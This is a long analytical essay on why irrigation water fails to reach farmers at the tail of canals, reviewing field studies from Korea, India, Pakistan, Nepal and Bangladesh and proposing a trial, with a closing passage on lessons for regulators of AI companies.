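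Wade thought an experiment in Gujarat might bring some of the same benefits to India. The government sold water in bulk to all the farmers on a small channel, who divided it and collected the fees among themselves. The channel served only about 400 acres of sugar cane, a valuable, low-risk crop, and Wade expected the arrangement to be harder to set up for larger groups and other crops.

Unlike the department, the associations left the design and construction of large structures to a national organisation, so their staff made their careers in running canals and handled only minor construction. Staff usually came from the area and spent their working lives there, so politicians had few transfers to sell. The government appointed the head of each larger association, who was normally the only outsider.

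Wade believed that loyalty mattered as well as incentives. Employees ate lunch in the same room and did callisthenics together on Friday mornings. Field stations competed at canal maintenance, fee collection, volleyball and making manure. He thought that explaining staff behaviour only by individual rewards and punishments would leave out something important about these associations.

### Inspectors from the ministry

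The danger of local ties is that a patroller, his headmen and staff who have known one another for years could agree to run the canal for their own benefit. Indian officials feared this, and Wade took the fear seriously. He thought outside inspection helped explain why it had not happened in South Korea.

At least once a year, a team from the agriculture ministry visited each association, sometimes for several days, to examine its accounts and the condition of its canals, whereas no outsider measured the repairs in Andhra Pradesh. The ministry also compared the associations on measures such as fee collection, staff numbers, and how much they spent on administration rather than maintenance, and gave prizes to the best.

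Korean staff therefore answered to the villages for their daily work and to the national government for how they ran the organisation. Wade's comparison cannot show how well either form of accountability would have worked alone, so it does not support the idea that a government can hand a canal to local people and stop inspecting it.

### Smaller canals and an authoritarian government

Wade did not claim that these rules explained all of the large difference in farm output between Indian and Korean canals. His evidence was narrow, since his book on South Korean irrigation centres on a single association, which he gave the pseudonym SY.

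Few canals in South Korea served more than 10,000 hectares, while a typical Indian canal served at least five times that area. The larger Korean systems were usually made up of smaller ones, each with its own water source, that could supply one another in a shortage. A farmer on a small canal can understand how it works and check what the staff tell him, so he has less need to trust them. Taiwan had a few similarly organised systems of more than 50,000 hectares, which suggests that large size need not rule out this kind of organisation, but Wade had made only short visits there.

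The climate also made the work easier. In South Korea, land was normally scarcer than water, and farmers on the canals grew only rice. Korean staff could get enough water to the crop without matching supply closely to demand, so Wade did not think they were especially good at running canals. An Indian patroller who behaved exactly like a Korean one would still have had less water to share.

Wade also suspected that people in rural Korea trusted one another more than people in rural India did, though he knew of no evidence comparing the two. FAO's *The role of tradition* supports the general point that a community's past experience of cooperation affects how much its members trust one another. If so, rules that worked in Korean villages might fail in villages where cooperation had often broken down. Wade answered that an organisation can create some trust of its own when the same 50 to 150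 people work together for most of their careers.

South Korea also had an authoritarian government and faced the threat of war with the North. Wade thought its political system made field staff more disciplined. A democratic state that copied the rules would not get the same discipline, and few people would want it to copy the political system too.

For these reasons he proposed experiments rather than wholesale imitation. He suggested starting by making the patrollers' employment contract more like the Korean one. This change would also make a good test, because a department could use the new contract on some distributaries of a canal and keep the old one on others, with the same canal, climate and government for both groups.

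### Villages that hired their own irrigators

Some villages in Andhra Pradesh had already appointed people to share out canal water, without the department's help. In *Village Republics*, first published in 1988, Wade (2008) tried to explain why these villages had done so when others nearby had not. He compared 31 villages on the Kurnool-Cuddapah Canal, which served about 120,000 hectares, with 10 villages that had no canal water.

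Wade's chapter in *Making the Commons Work* describes four things that an organised village might have: its own council, its own fund, field guards employed to keep animals and thieves out of the crops, and "common irrigators" employed to distribute the canal water. This council was separate from the one set up by law, which did nothing in any of these villages. Eight of the 31 irrigated villages had all four, eleven had some of them, and twelve had none. Wade did not choose the villages at random, so these proportions are weak evidence about the region as a whole.

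In a village of just over 3,000 people that Wade called K, a council of about nine men appointed twelve common irrigators each year after the heavy rains ended. They worked for up to two and a half months and covered about 1,200 acres of rice. Until they started, farmers took water on a first-come, first-served basis. Afterwards, each field got enough water to wet it thoroughly, then had to wait until every other field on the same outlet had got the same. A farmer who took water for himself had to explain himself to the council. In a drought the council might fine him 20 to 50 rupees, at a time when a labourer earned about 4 rupees a day, but Wade thought the public embarrassment hurt more.

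At that wage, the common irrigators would have cost about 3 rupees an acre for the season. Every farmer paid them in grain at harvest, when no farmer could claim he had none. If a farmer refused, the irrigators could neglect his field the next year.

The council paid its field guards differently. After the harvest, herders brought between 9,000 and 13,000 sheep and goats to graze on K's stubble. Every four days the council held an auction in which farmers bid to have a flock spend its nights on their land, because the manure was valuable. Half of each winning bid went to the herder and half to the village fund, which took in about 5,000 rupees in six weeks. This let the council pay the guards without having to collect a contribution from every farmer. The guards also kept all of the fines for small cases of stray animals and a quarter of the larger fines, which gave them a reason to stay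 alert.

Wade described a severe drought that threatened to break these arrangements. Farmers began to fear that anyone who waited his turn would get nothing. In terms of the payoff table, their confidence was falling towards the point where each would take water early. The council hired more water guards and sent the village crier round to warn people not to interfere with the common irrigators. The extra guards could catch thieves, and they also reassured everyone else that waiting was still safe.

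### Why the tail was better organised

Villages with most or all of these institutions tended to lie along the last third of a distributary. Wade argued that this was because farmers there had more to lose. Near the head, water was plentiful enough for farmers to manage without common irrigators. Further down, the supply was smaller and less steady, and if one farmer took extra water, another could lose his crop.

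Soil added to the difference, because land lower down had more black soil, which holds moisture well and supports a wider range of rain-fed crops. These crops left more stubble, so more herders wanted to bring their animals. The animals increased the danger to crops still standing in the fields, but the village could also sell the grazing to pay for guards. Of the ten villages without canal water, eight had field guards and six had a council, so irrigation alone could not explain why villages organised. Wade concluded that the main cause was the risk of losing crops.

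Wade's finding is a problem for the economist Mancur Olson's theory that people outside small groups will not contribute to a common goal unless somebody can punish or reward them individually. The organised villages fined offenders, but any village could have introduced fines. Wade thought some did so because their farmers had more to gain. He still considered punishment necessary, and cited Margaret McKean's research on Japan, where even villagers strongly committed to their common land needed penalties to enforce the rules.

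There must be a limit to how far scarcity encourages cooperation. In a village that gets no canal water, like the tail village in Bihar, common irrigators have nothing to distribute. Organisation near the tail also does not restrain farmers at the head. At the eighth outlet in the earlier example, which gets 5 of the 10 units it is entitled to, common irrigators could share those 5 fairly, but to get the other 5, the village would have to persuade somebody further up the canal to take less.

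### Getting more water from upstream

One way villages did this was to secretly block the outlets of villages above them. Wade found that this was done by common irrigators, the men each village employed to enforce the rules among its own farmers. Their employers approved of their breaking the rules elsewhere, because the irrigators answered to one village and not to the whole canal. When a tail-end village blocked the outlet of a village that was taking too much, it may have made the distribution fairer, but it also gave upstream farmers another reason to distrust those below.

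Villages at the tail of the Kurnool-Cuddapah Canal also made side payments to officials to make sure they got water, according to the case summary that Aggarwal and Brady of Arizona State University wrote for the SES Library. Wade reported such payments too.

It is less clear whether the money for bribes came from the village funds. Wade's examples of what the councils paid for, besides the guards, include repairing wells, catching monkeys, and contributing to a primary school and an animal infirmary, but not bribes. Farmers could have collected that money separately. Either way, a village with a council could raise money and bargain with officials more easily than farmers acting alone, so good organisation within a village may have helped keep the sale of water above the outlet profitable.

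### Monitors who answer to users

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made a general principle of accountability to users. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she argued that where shared resources have lasted, the people who watch for rule-breaking are usually users themselves or answer to the users. A monitor employed by a distant government may lose nothing by ignoring a theft, and may gain if the thief pays him. A monitor who depends on the same water, or whose neighbours can dismiss him, risks losing water or his job.

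Good rules can also make monitoring cheaper. Under the fixed turns used in north-west India, the farmer whose turn is next knows to the minute when the water should be his, so he watches the farmer before him and no one else has to pay for monitoring. In K, no farmer could be trusted to decide when his own rice had enough water, so the village had to pay somebody to decide for him.

Her principle doesn't specify which users the monitor answers to. A patroller who could keep his job by pleasing farmers near the head of the canal would be accountable to irrigators, but he might do as much harm to farmers at the tail as a patroller who took bribes.

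The best-known statistical comparison comes from Nepal, where farmers run many irrigation systems themselves. Ostrom's *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital* compares 183 systems run by farmers with 48 run by a government agency. Farmers delivered adequate and predictable water to the tail on only 53 per cent of their systems, but the agency did so on only 11 per cent, or about five. The farmer-run systems were also generally better maintained and grew more crops a year, although most of the agency's systems had steel gates and concrete-lined canals.

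### Size, slope and selection

Farmer-run systems in Nepal tend to be smaller, and small systems are easier to manage. John Ambler of the Ford Foundation, which paid for part of the research, raised this objection early on. Ostrom and her colleagues responded by adding larger farmer-run systems and smaller agency-run ones to compare systems of similar size. The farmer-run systems still did better, even when the researchers allowed for slope and other physical differences.

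These checks make it unlikely that size or terrain explains the whole gap, but they cannot show how farmers would manage a canal much larger than any they run now. Wade's 1986 paper lists conditions that favour collective management, including few users, clear boundaries, homes close to the resource, and cheating that others can easily notice. A Nepalese village channel may meet all of these conditions, but the main canal of a 100,000-hectare scheme meets hardly any, even if each village along it meets them.

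Selection is harder to deal with. Farmers who cannot cooperate may abandon their system, which may then never enter a database of working systems. A government agency may also have built canals where farmers had tried and failed, or had never thought it worth trying. Both would make farmer management look better than it is. Ostrom acknowledged that some farmer-run systems had failed completely.

The data began with 135 case studies, many of them by Prachanda Pradhan and Robert Yoder, who specialised in farmer-run irrigation. The team visited 80 systems to fill gaps and check the information, and found that its earlier coding had been accurate. But the visits don't protect against a biased choice of systems, since researchers who admire farmer-run irrigation might choose to write about the best examples.

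Other publications add less independent support than they seem to. Regmi's *Self-Governance in Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems in Nepal* cites Wai Fung Lam's finding that farmer-run systems had better yields, grew more crops a year and got more water to the tail, but Lam's work drew on the same database as Ostrom's. *Institutions, Incentives, and Irrigation in Nepal*, a report based on four years of research, also found that farmers outperformed the government, and attributed this to the incentives of farmers and officials.

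### When the head needs the tail

Ostrom's explanation for the result may be more useful than the result. Many farmer-run systems in Nepal divert river water with a temporary dam of mud and wood, which farmers have to repair or rebuild every year. Farmers at the head of the canal do not have enough labour to do this alone. If the work takes 100 people and they can supply 40, they need another 60 from further down, who can refuse to come unless they get a fair share of the water.

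If the government then builds a permanent concrete intake that takes only 20 people to maintain, the head-end farmers no longer need help from the tail. Ostrom found that systems with permanent intakes performed worse than those without, and that farmers shared water more equally where maintenance took a lot of labour. But lining the canals improved performance, because less water leaked away before it reached the tail. The harm came from agencies removing the tail-end farmers' bargaining power without giving them anything in return, rather than from modern engineering itself.

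This gives the farmer at the first outlet a reason to care about the farmer at the last, which the trust argument did not. It also suggests that tail-end farmers' influence depends on contributing something that head-end farmers cannot replace. In Nepal they contribute labour. Elsewhere, water charges could serve the same purpose if the fees were spent on the canal where they were collected and the canal could not cover its costs without fees from the tail. Ostrom noted that officials in Nepal's agency-run systems did not collect fees consistently or spend them on the canal that had produced them.

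Scattered landholdings had a similar effect in Wade's villages. A farmer might have one plot beside an outlet and another at the end of a different field channel. He lost as much from unrestrained water use at the second plot as he gained at the first, so he had reason to support rules that applied to everyone. Wade pointed out that a few powerful families with all their land close to the water would have had no interest in such rules.

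### Councils of rich men

The village councils were not democratic. Their members came from the dominant caste and the wealthier landowning families, and did not claim to represent anyone else. The councils and their employees were only loosely accountable to a yearly meeting of each village's farmers. Wade thought the members' power helped the system work, because people took a summons from such men seriously.

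The benefits of organisation are difficult to separate from those of influence. Aggarwal and Brady describe small farms at the head of the Kurnool-Cuddapah Canal and a few very large landlords at its tail. In Pakistan's Punjab, Jacoby and Mansuri found that the tail got more water where its landowners held more land. Well-organised villages at the tail of the canal Wade studied might have obtained water partly because their councils included men whom an engineer could not ignore. Wade found that differences in caste structure and factions did little to explain which villages organised, but that finding doesn't show how much water they obtained afterwards, or why.

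We also do not know how fairly the villages shared their water. Wade was confident that the rules improved both output and the distribution of water, but he could not test this because he could not find pairs of villages with similar soil and water where only one had a council. The rule that every field be wetted in turn should have protected small farmers. But the common irrigators decided when a field had had enough, and they owed their jobs to the large landowners. Small farmers might therefore still have planted crops that needed less water, as they did on the Tungabhadra canal, rather than risk a dispute.

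Researchers still disagree about how much inequality among users damages cooperation over shared resources (Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson, *Unequal Irrigators*). A large landowner may organise a channel because he gains enough from it to justify the effort, and then use the organisation to water his own land first.

Governments and aid agencies have reasons to overlook this. *Colonial and Contemporary Ideologies of 'Community Management'* (Mosse 1999), which is about village reservoirs in South India, argues that development institutions describe rural society in ways that suit themselves. A department that wants villagers to pay for maintenance has reason to describe the village as a community ready to take charge, without asking who speaks for it or where their land lies.

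## What reforms and field experiments show

Governments have handed canals to farmers, rebuilt them and, much less often, changed what officials gain from running them well. The four explanations for water shortages at the tail lead to different predictions about the results.

| Explanation | If farmers take over the canal | If the government rebuilds the structures | If officials' incentives change |
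|---|---|---|---|
| Officials sell water, works and postings | The tail gains, provided officials really lose control of the gates and the money | Little lasting gain, because contractors skimp and staff can still sell exceptions | A large gain, especially if posts are no longer for sale |
| Influential irrigators bend the allocation | The tail loses where the larger landowners are at the head, and may gain where they are at the tail | A gain that lasts until powerful farmers alter the outlets | Little gain unless politicians also lose their hold over staff |
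| Design and measurement are poor | Little change, because the channel is the same | A large gain, even with the same staff | Little gain, because staff cannot deliver water that the canal cannot carry |
| Staff do not answer to irrigators | The tail gains if the new managers depend on its votes, labour or fees | Little gain, or a loss if the head no longer needs the tail's labour | A gain if farmers help to decide which staff keep their jobs |

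If influential irrigators skew the allocation of water, handing a canal over to farmers could leave the tail worse off than before. No other explanation predicts this. The prediction is also the easiest to test, because Jacoby and Mansuri's lobbying index shows which end of a channel has the larger landowners.

### Andhra Pradesh's 1997 law

In 1997 Andhra Pradesh, the state where Wade had worked, passed a law that gave farmers formal duties over its canals. According to *United on Divisive Waters* (Krakowski and Mazur, 2025), Andhra Pradesh and Goa were the first two Indian states to do so, and 16 states now have water users' associations. Landowners, usually from one or two villages, elect each association's governing body, which maintains the channels, shares out the water, collects fees and settles disputes. A committee for each distributary coordinates the associations along it, and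 another committee oversees the whole scheme.

The case studies that Krakowski and Mazur summarise are encouraging. Researchers in Andhra Pradesh and Gujarat found that farmers had more water once the associations were working, and shared it more evenly. Head-end farmers realised that they needed tail-end farmers to help maintain the canal, and began to leave them their share of the water to keep that help. Ostrom had described the same bargain on canals that Nepalese farmers ran themselves.

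It is hard to tell how much of this the law achieved. Many Indian associations began where farmers had already organised themselves or a charity had trained them, and those villages might have shared water better even without a law. Krakowski and Mazur also cite a study that found no evidence of local elites taking over the associations, but that study is from Gujarat.

Mollinga's later fieldwork suggests that the market in postings survived the reform, so engineers still had to recover what they had paid for their posts, even though farmers now held elections further down the canal.

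### Riots and village disputes

Krakowski and Mazur's own study covers the whole country, but it measures conflict rather than water. States passed their laws in different years, so they could compare changes in states that had adopted associations with those in states that had not. Riots fell by about a third within three years of a law and by nearly two-thirds after a decade. A second method, based on how the laws affected the share of irrigation schemes under government management, showed a smaller fall in rural riots of about 20 per cent. In survey data, reports of conflict within villages fell by 62 per cent.

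The researchers think farmers had more to lose by fighting once irrigation made their work more productive. They found that people did more farm work, had better access to irrigation and reported more cooperation over water. Neither higher public spending on irrigation nor a general fall in crime explained the results.

This is only indirect evidence about the tail. Villages may have stopped fighting because water now reached everyone, or because the farmers at the tail had given up and dug wells. The figures on who managed irrigation also come from a census of minor schemes, which normally cover no more than 2,000 hectares. Canals like the Tungabhadra are many times larger, and a village association there has much less influence over the water that reaches it.

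Krakowski and Mazur suggest that the Indian reforms worked because they transferred administrative, political and financial powers together. They contrast these changes with a reform of India's health services, in which local bodies gained administrative but not financial control, and child mortality rose.

### Associations without control

A water users' association can exist without taking over any control of a canal. Vishal Narain studied these associations in the northern state of Haryana and found that they were arms of the bureaucracy. Canal staff there did not answer to farmers, so the associations' record cannot show what happens when staff do. It is also risky to judge a reform by the number of associations a state has registered. It would be more useful to know whether an association can dismiss a patroller, keep the fees it collects and change a gate's setting without an engineer's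 permission.

Even an association with real powers can fail if the richer farmers do not need it. *Local Water Management in Tiruchi District*, a study from Tamil Nadu, describes an old custom under which every household sent a worker to help clear the supply channels, hired a substitute, or paid. It argues that private bore wells and free electricity have given rich farmers, who benefit most from them, less reason to look for a shared solution. A landowner who can pump all the water he needs loses little if the channel silts up. When he withdraws, his poorer neighbours lose his money and labour, and probably also the person best able to put pressure on the department.

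### Farmer organisations in Pakistan's Punjab

Pakistan began a more ambitious transfer in 1997. *The impact of water users associations on the productivity of irrigated agriculture* describes a plan with three layers. The provincial irrigation departments were to become financially independent authorities in charge of the river barrages. Area water boards would run the canals from the barrages down to the distributaries. Farmer organisations would run and maintain the distributaries and the smaller channels.

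In Punjab province, the government transferred several large canal systems to elected farmer organisations in stages, so farmers managed some channels while similar ones nearby stayed with the department. Jacoby and colleagues used this to measure how farmer control affected the water reaching the tail. They had daily gauge readings from the head and tail of each channel between 2006 and 2014.

The three researchers compared channels whose farmer organisations formed early with those whose organisations formed late, according to Brookings' *The elusive promise of local governance*, a summary by one of them. They also compared transferred channels with nearby channels in neighbouring administrative zones that the reform had not yet reached.

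Upstream farmers took substantially more water after the transfer. Land at the head rose in value by 9 per cent, while the total agricultural surplus fell. Both can happen if farmers at the head gain less from the extra water than farmers at the tail lose, as in the earlier lobbying example.

The tail lost most where large landowners dominated the head. Jacoby, Mansuri and Fatima's *Decentralization and redistribution*, an earlier version of the study, also found that theft increased more on channels with larger landowners upstream. Smaller farmers who shared an outlet with those landowners probably gained too.

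An elected body might fail farmers at the tail even if the election is honest and every farmer owns the same amount of land, because the outlets that gain from the existing division can outnumber those that lose. Suppose each of the ten outlets has one vote and the canal carries its full 100 units. The first five outlets gain, the next two get exactly their share, and the last three lose. A proposal to enforce the official shares would fail by five votes to three, with two outlets indifferent. If the canal carries only 90 units, the seventh outlet also loses, but the proposal still fails by five votes to four.

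The summary suggests giving tail-end farmers exclusive control of the farmer organisations. These farmers get their water only if everyone upstream leaves enough in the channel, so they have the strongest reason to enforce the official shares. But farmers at the last three outlets could also try to narrow the openings at the head and take more than 10 units per outlet, so someone outside the channel would still have to measure the flow. The summary also says that farmer organisations need continual support from higher levels of government in setting and enforcing the rules.

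The gauge readings may be biased if department staff still took them after the transfer. A dry tail now reflected badly on the farmers who had taken over the department's work, so staff had some reason to make the new organisations look worse. This bias would not easily explain why the tail lost more where large landowners were at the head, unless staff distorted the readings most on those channels.

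These results are hard to reconcile with the prediction that tail-end farmers gain once officials lose control of a channel. The department may have taken bribes, but it seems to have restrained head-end farmers more than the farmer organisations did. An official has to worry that tail-end farmers will persuade his superiors to remove him, but a farmer organisation that owes its election to head-end farmers doesn't have to worry about being removed in this way. The gauges cannot show whether the organisation's leaders charged for the extra water or let their supporters take it for free.

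### Elected water councils in Orissa

The eastern Indian state of Orissa, now called Odisha, had the opposite experience. Under a 2002 law, the state set up elected water councils called *Pani Panchayats*, each covering 300 to 600 hectares. Each council has about 15 areas, and farmers elect a committee of three for each area, with one member from its upper, middle and lower parts. The three take turns representing their area on the council's executive committee.

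*Decentralization and Spatial (Mis-)Allocation of Irrigation Water* (Das and Dutta, 2023) surveyed 1,423 farmers under 80 of these councils in 2019. The state does not meter the water, so farmers reported how many times they had received it that season and ten years earlier. Each release from the department usually lasts seven to ten days, but a farmer far from the canal may miss it if others take too much.

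By 2019 every area in the sample had a council, so the researchers compared councils by the number of six-year terms they had begun, and looked at how the same farmers' water supply changed as their council got older. Without a council, a farmer one kilometre from the canal received 1.6 fewer releases a season than one right beside it. Each term narrowed the gap by about 0.9 releases. (The paper's text gives this as 0.09, but its estimates are per 100 metres.) At that rate, two terms would have closed the gap.

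Farmers farther from the canal also earned more from their crops as the councils got older. They grew about the same amount of rice but sold it at a higher price, possibly because a better water supply had improved the grain. They also became more likely to buy land. Without a council, each extra 100 metres from the canal cost a farmer an estimated revenue loss of about 3,800 rupees. That estimate is too large to apply far from the canal, because the loss at one kilometre would be 38,000 rupees, while average revenue ten years earlier was only about 22,000.

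Das and Dutta think the councils helped because distant farmers could complain to them. About 80 per cent of farmers spoke to a council member at least once a season, and the proportion rose with distance beyond about 700 metres from the canal. The improvement was greater among farmers who had regular contact with members. Das and Dutta found no clear evidence that older councils spent more on the channels, so construction probably does not explain the result.

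The water figures are much less reliable than Punjab's, because they depend on what farmers remembered after ten years. Farmers beside the canal also reported about three more releases a season for each council term, compared with an average of seven at the start, which looks suspicious because the researchers expected the councils to restrain them. The department may have sent more water to areas with older councils, or farmers there may have remembered the past as drier than it was. Farmers beside the canal could also have taken less water each time, which a count of releases would not show.

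Das and Dutta (2025) later published a peer-reviewed version under the same title, with the same main conclusion.

### Why the two reforms may have differed

In Orissa, the councils helped most where landholdings were unequal, while in Punjab, farmer control did the most harm where large landowners dominated the head. These findings do not directly conflict, because Das and Dutta measured how unequal the holdings were but not which end the large landowners occupied. If many of Orissa's larger landowners lived far from the canal, the same theory could explain both results.

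The distances in the two studies also differed. The average plot in Orissa was 355 metres from the canal, whereas half of the Punjab channels were longer than about nine kilometres. A council member in Orissa could walk from the canal to a dry field in a few minutes. At that distance, farmers can see who is taking water, which makes it easier to complain about a particular neighbour.

Orissa's rules also protected farmers in the lower part of each area. In the ten-outlet example, farmers at the head could defeat a proposal to share water fairly because they had half the votes. On a committee with one member each from the upper, middle and lower parts, the upper part has only one vote in three. The protection was incomplete, since 43 per cent of the executive committee members interviewed came from the upper part and 22 per cent from the lower. Members also owned more land than ordinary farmers,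 an average of about 4.9 acres compared with 2.8.

No study has separated the effect of reserving seats for tail-end farmers from the effect of the shorter distances. Reserving such seats on long channels in Punjab would show whether they help where neighbours cannot watch one another as easily.

### A game about taking turns

The last farmer can run short even if everyone obeys the rules. In *From position to payoff*, Zaman, Jeuland and colleagues (2026) tested this through a game with 60 rice farmers in northern Bangladesh, where farmers share water from electric or solar pumps, not canals. Groups of five shared an imaginary pump and decided in each round how much to pay towards its upkeep and how much water to take. The researchers assigned positions at random, so the last farmer was not last because he was poor or badly connected. The farmers could not talk to one another.

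Each step back in the order of taking water reduced a farmer's take by about 2.1 units and his income by about 2 tokens. If each step had the same effect, the fifth farmer took about 8 units less than the first. Most of this difference arose because less water was left when his turn came, not because he behaved differently.

For the first ten rounds, farmers took water in order. The next ten rounds had quotas based on each farmer's crop, like the crop zoning on Indian canals. The quotas stopped farmers from taking too much, but those at the end still ran short. If five farmers have quotas of 10 units each and there are only 40 units, the first four can stay within their quotas and leave nothing for the fifth. To protect the fifth farmer, the quotas would have to shrink with the supply, in this case to 8 units each.

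The last ten rounds combined rotating turns with audits and penalties. This made incomes more stable, but going late was still a disadvantage. The three sets of rules came in the same order, so practice or tiredness could explain part of any difference between them, although the researchers found little sign that farmers learned within each set.

The game's results support the engineers' view that honest staff cannot deliver water a canal does not have. The results are weaker evidence that better rules would prevent theft on a real canal, because farmers in the game could not bribe the auditor or complain to a politician.

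### Voting on where to build channels

Xavier Giné and three colleagues planned an unusually large field experiment in Telangana that could show whether farmers build better channels when they control the work. It was to cover 240 villages, each with its own tank, or small reservoir. The state was repairing the tanks but had left farmers to distribute the water below them. *The Power of Agency*, a project description from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, says the researchers would measure how farmers shared the water, how their crops did and how well they maintained the channels.

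*The Power of Agency and Agricultural Transformation* (Gine 2019), the experiment's public registration, describes the design. In some villages farmers choose the site of a new channel by secret ballot, while in others the researchers choose it without consulting them. The researchers also vary whether a contractor builds the channel or a village official and leading farmers receive the money and organise the work. In another 48 villages, farmers get no channel but receive cash equal to its cost per person. Comparing these villages with the others shows whether a channel is worth more to farmers than the money it costs.

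Before the vote, the researchers ask farmers how much each site is worth to them, using a method that encourages truthful answers. In villages without a vote, the researchers pick the site with the highest total value. If farmers who vote also choose the highest-value site, any difference between the two groups of villages comes from having a say rather than from a better channel.

A vote may not select the most valuable channel. Suppose that 16 farmers near the tank would each gain 1,000 rupees from one channel, and 14 farmers further away would each gain 3,000 from another. The first channel would win the vote, although it is worth 16,000 rupees in total and the second is worth 42,000. In a pilot in 20 villages, the site with the highest total value always won, which suggests that majorities near a tank do not usually outvote a more valuable channel for farmers further away. However, the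 ballot in the main trial offers only the three most valuable sites, so it cannot show what farmers would choose from an unrestricted list. The most valuable channel may also be the one that serves a large landowner, because he has more rupees at stake.

When Gine last updated the registration in June 2023, it listed the trial as unfinished and gave no results. The findings will have little relevance to Wade's engineers, because a village tank has no long main canal on which a department can sell water. They could be more relevant to contracts. If village leaders can build a sound channel for what a contractor is paid to build a poor one, part of the waste on public works may be avoidable.

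### Changing what officials stand to lose

These reforms all tried to change who controls the water but left officials' careers largely unchanged. The best evidence on changing officials' incentives comes from agencies that supply water and sanitation to households. Jennifer Davis studied such agencies in India and Pakistan and found that corruption fell after changes in whom staff answered to and in how much guilt or loss of respect they suffered for misconduct such as taking bribes.

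A simple calculation shows why both changes might matter. Suppose a patroller can take a bribe of 300 rupees, with a 5 per cent chance of being reported and losing 2,000. The risk costs him 100 rupees on average, and he would give up another 50 to avoid the shame. The total of 150 is less than the bribe, so he takes it. If a complaints system doubles the risk of getting caught, the total rises to 250. It also rises to 250 if his colleagues start to despise bribe-takers and he would now give up 150 to avoid the shame. He still takes the bribe in either case, but if both changes happen, the total is 350 and he refuses.

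Shame can also encourage corruption. In Indonesia, many irrigation officials felt obliged to join in the payments, and an honest official risked losing his colleagues' goodwill as well as money.

Davis's findings come from case studies, not an experiment, and may not carry over to canals. A household knows when its tap is dry and can often identify the employee who asked for money, but a tail-end farmer may not know whether his water disappeared at the next outlet or 50 kilometres away. The engineer in Wade's account also had to recover the price of his post, so he might respond to a complaints system by taking the money from contractors instead.

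### Which predictions held

The prediction about large landowners has held up in the most demanding test. Jacoby and colleagues had flow measurements, a comparison group and a reform that changed who ran the channel, and they found that the tail lost most where the theory predicted. The prediction that replacing officials with farmers would by itself improve results failed in Punjab. Evidence from Orissa suggests that local control can help the tail, but it is weaker, and the distances there were short.

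When farmers took over existing channels, the water supply at the tail changed more than the design explanation predicted. It fell in Punjab and apparently rose in Orissa, and neither place had a rebuilding programme that could explain the change. Design still limits what good management can do, as the crop quotas in Bangladesh showed. The Kurnool-Cuddapah repairs of 1980 also helped the tail, but only after police arrested a farmer who resisted them, so they support both the engineers' explanation and the one that blames influential irrigators.

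The evidence still supports making canal staff answer to irrigators, but it matters which irrigators, because farmers at the head and tail want different things from the same official. Wade's claim about postings remains almost untested, because none of these reforms stopped ministers from selling transfers. We do not know how much water would reach the tail if engineers no longer had to buy their jobs.

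### A trial that could decide between them

Punjab would be a good place for a trial because it has hundreds of channels with gauges at both ends. Researchers could choose 200 channels where the larger landowners are at the head and 200 where they are at the tail, then randomly divide each set into five equal groups. The department would run the first group as before. Organisations elected by all the farmers on a channel would run the second, and organisations elected only by farmers at the tail would run the third. In the fourth, the department would restore every outlet to its official size and clear the silt. In the fifth, the department's staff would keep running the channels but earn a bonus when the tail received its share.

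People with no connection to the department or the farmers would read the gauges. They would also measure the outlets every January, when the canals are dry, as researchers did in Chishtian.

If the bonus brought water to the tail regardless of where the large landowners had their land, officials' incentives would be the main problem. If it worked only where the large landowners were at the tail, staff would still be giving in to pressure. If an organisation elected by farmers at the tail did much better than one elected by farmers along the whole channel, whom the managers answered to would matter more than whether they were farmers or officials.

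Researchers could learn from the repaired channels even if the repairs failed. If the outlets were still the right size three years later but the tail was dry, the canal would be losing too much water or farmers would have been allotted more than it could supply. If somebody had widened the outlets again, the researchers could check whether most of the widened ones were on large landowners' land. They would also need to ask what each farmer had paid, to tell whether staff had sold the water or been pressured into giving it.

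Testing the market in postings would take a larger trial, because one executive engineer is responsible for many channels. The government would have to choose whole divisions at random, guarantee their engineers three years in post and publish the reason for any earlier transfer. If Wade was right, more water should reach the tail in those divisions, and engineers should neglect fewer of the repairs that take more than a year to show benefits. The minister who controls transfers would have to consent to the trial, and on Wade's account he would give up one of his main sources of money by doing so.

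## What canal departments suggest about regulators of leading AI firms

No published study appears to compare irrigation departments with the bodies that oversee leading AI companies. Some scholars have applied Ostrom's ideas about shared resources to AI's training data and computing power, but they focus on who should manage those resources. Any lessons for AI regulators are therefore inferences, and people could draw quite different ones.

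A sceptic could take the engineers Wade studied as a warning against outside overseers in general, since the officials in charge of the water often sold it. A critic could reply that delivering water to farmers is too different from restraining a few rich companies for the comparison to hold. Someone more practical could use the canals' long record of which arrangements fail to design a better overseer.

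The choice among these views depends partly on how easily outsiders can check an overseer's decisions, how much the overseer relies on the companies for information, who controls its appointments, who pays for it, and whether the people it protects can see the results and complain.

### The overseers in late 2026

The European Union has gone furthest. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. The office can demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also interview a company's staff or cut the company off from the EU market, as AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*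 (2026) reports.

The United States has no federal regulator of this kind. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests leading models, but President Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. On 29 September 2026 he signed a voluntary accord with executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

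State legislators have also taken up outside checks. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. California's AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the government and give the public a way to report their misconduct.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more than the accord requires. In September both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with much the same access as employees. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for what it calls a pilot (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

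### Restraining companies instead of rationing water

Irrigation engineers ration water that farmers need. AI regulators mostly limit what companies may do, and a company loses nothing if its regulator never contacts it. An official with nothing to withhold would find it hard to extort money in the way Wade described.

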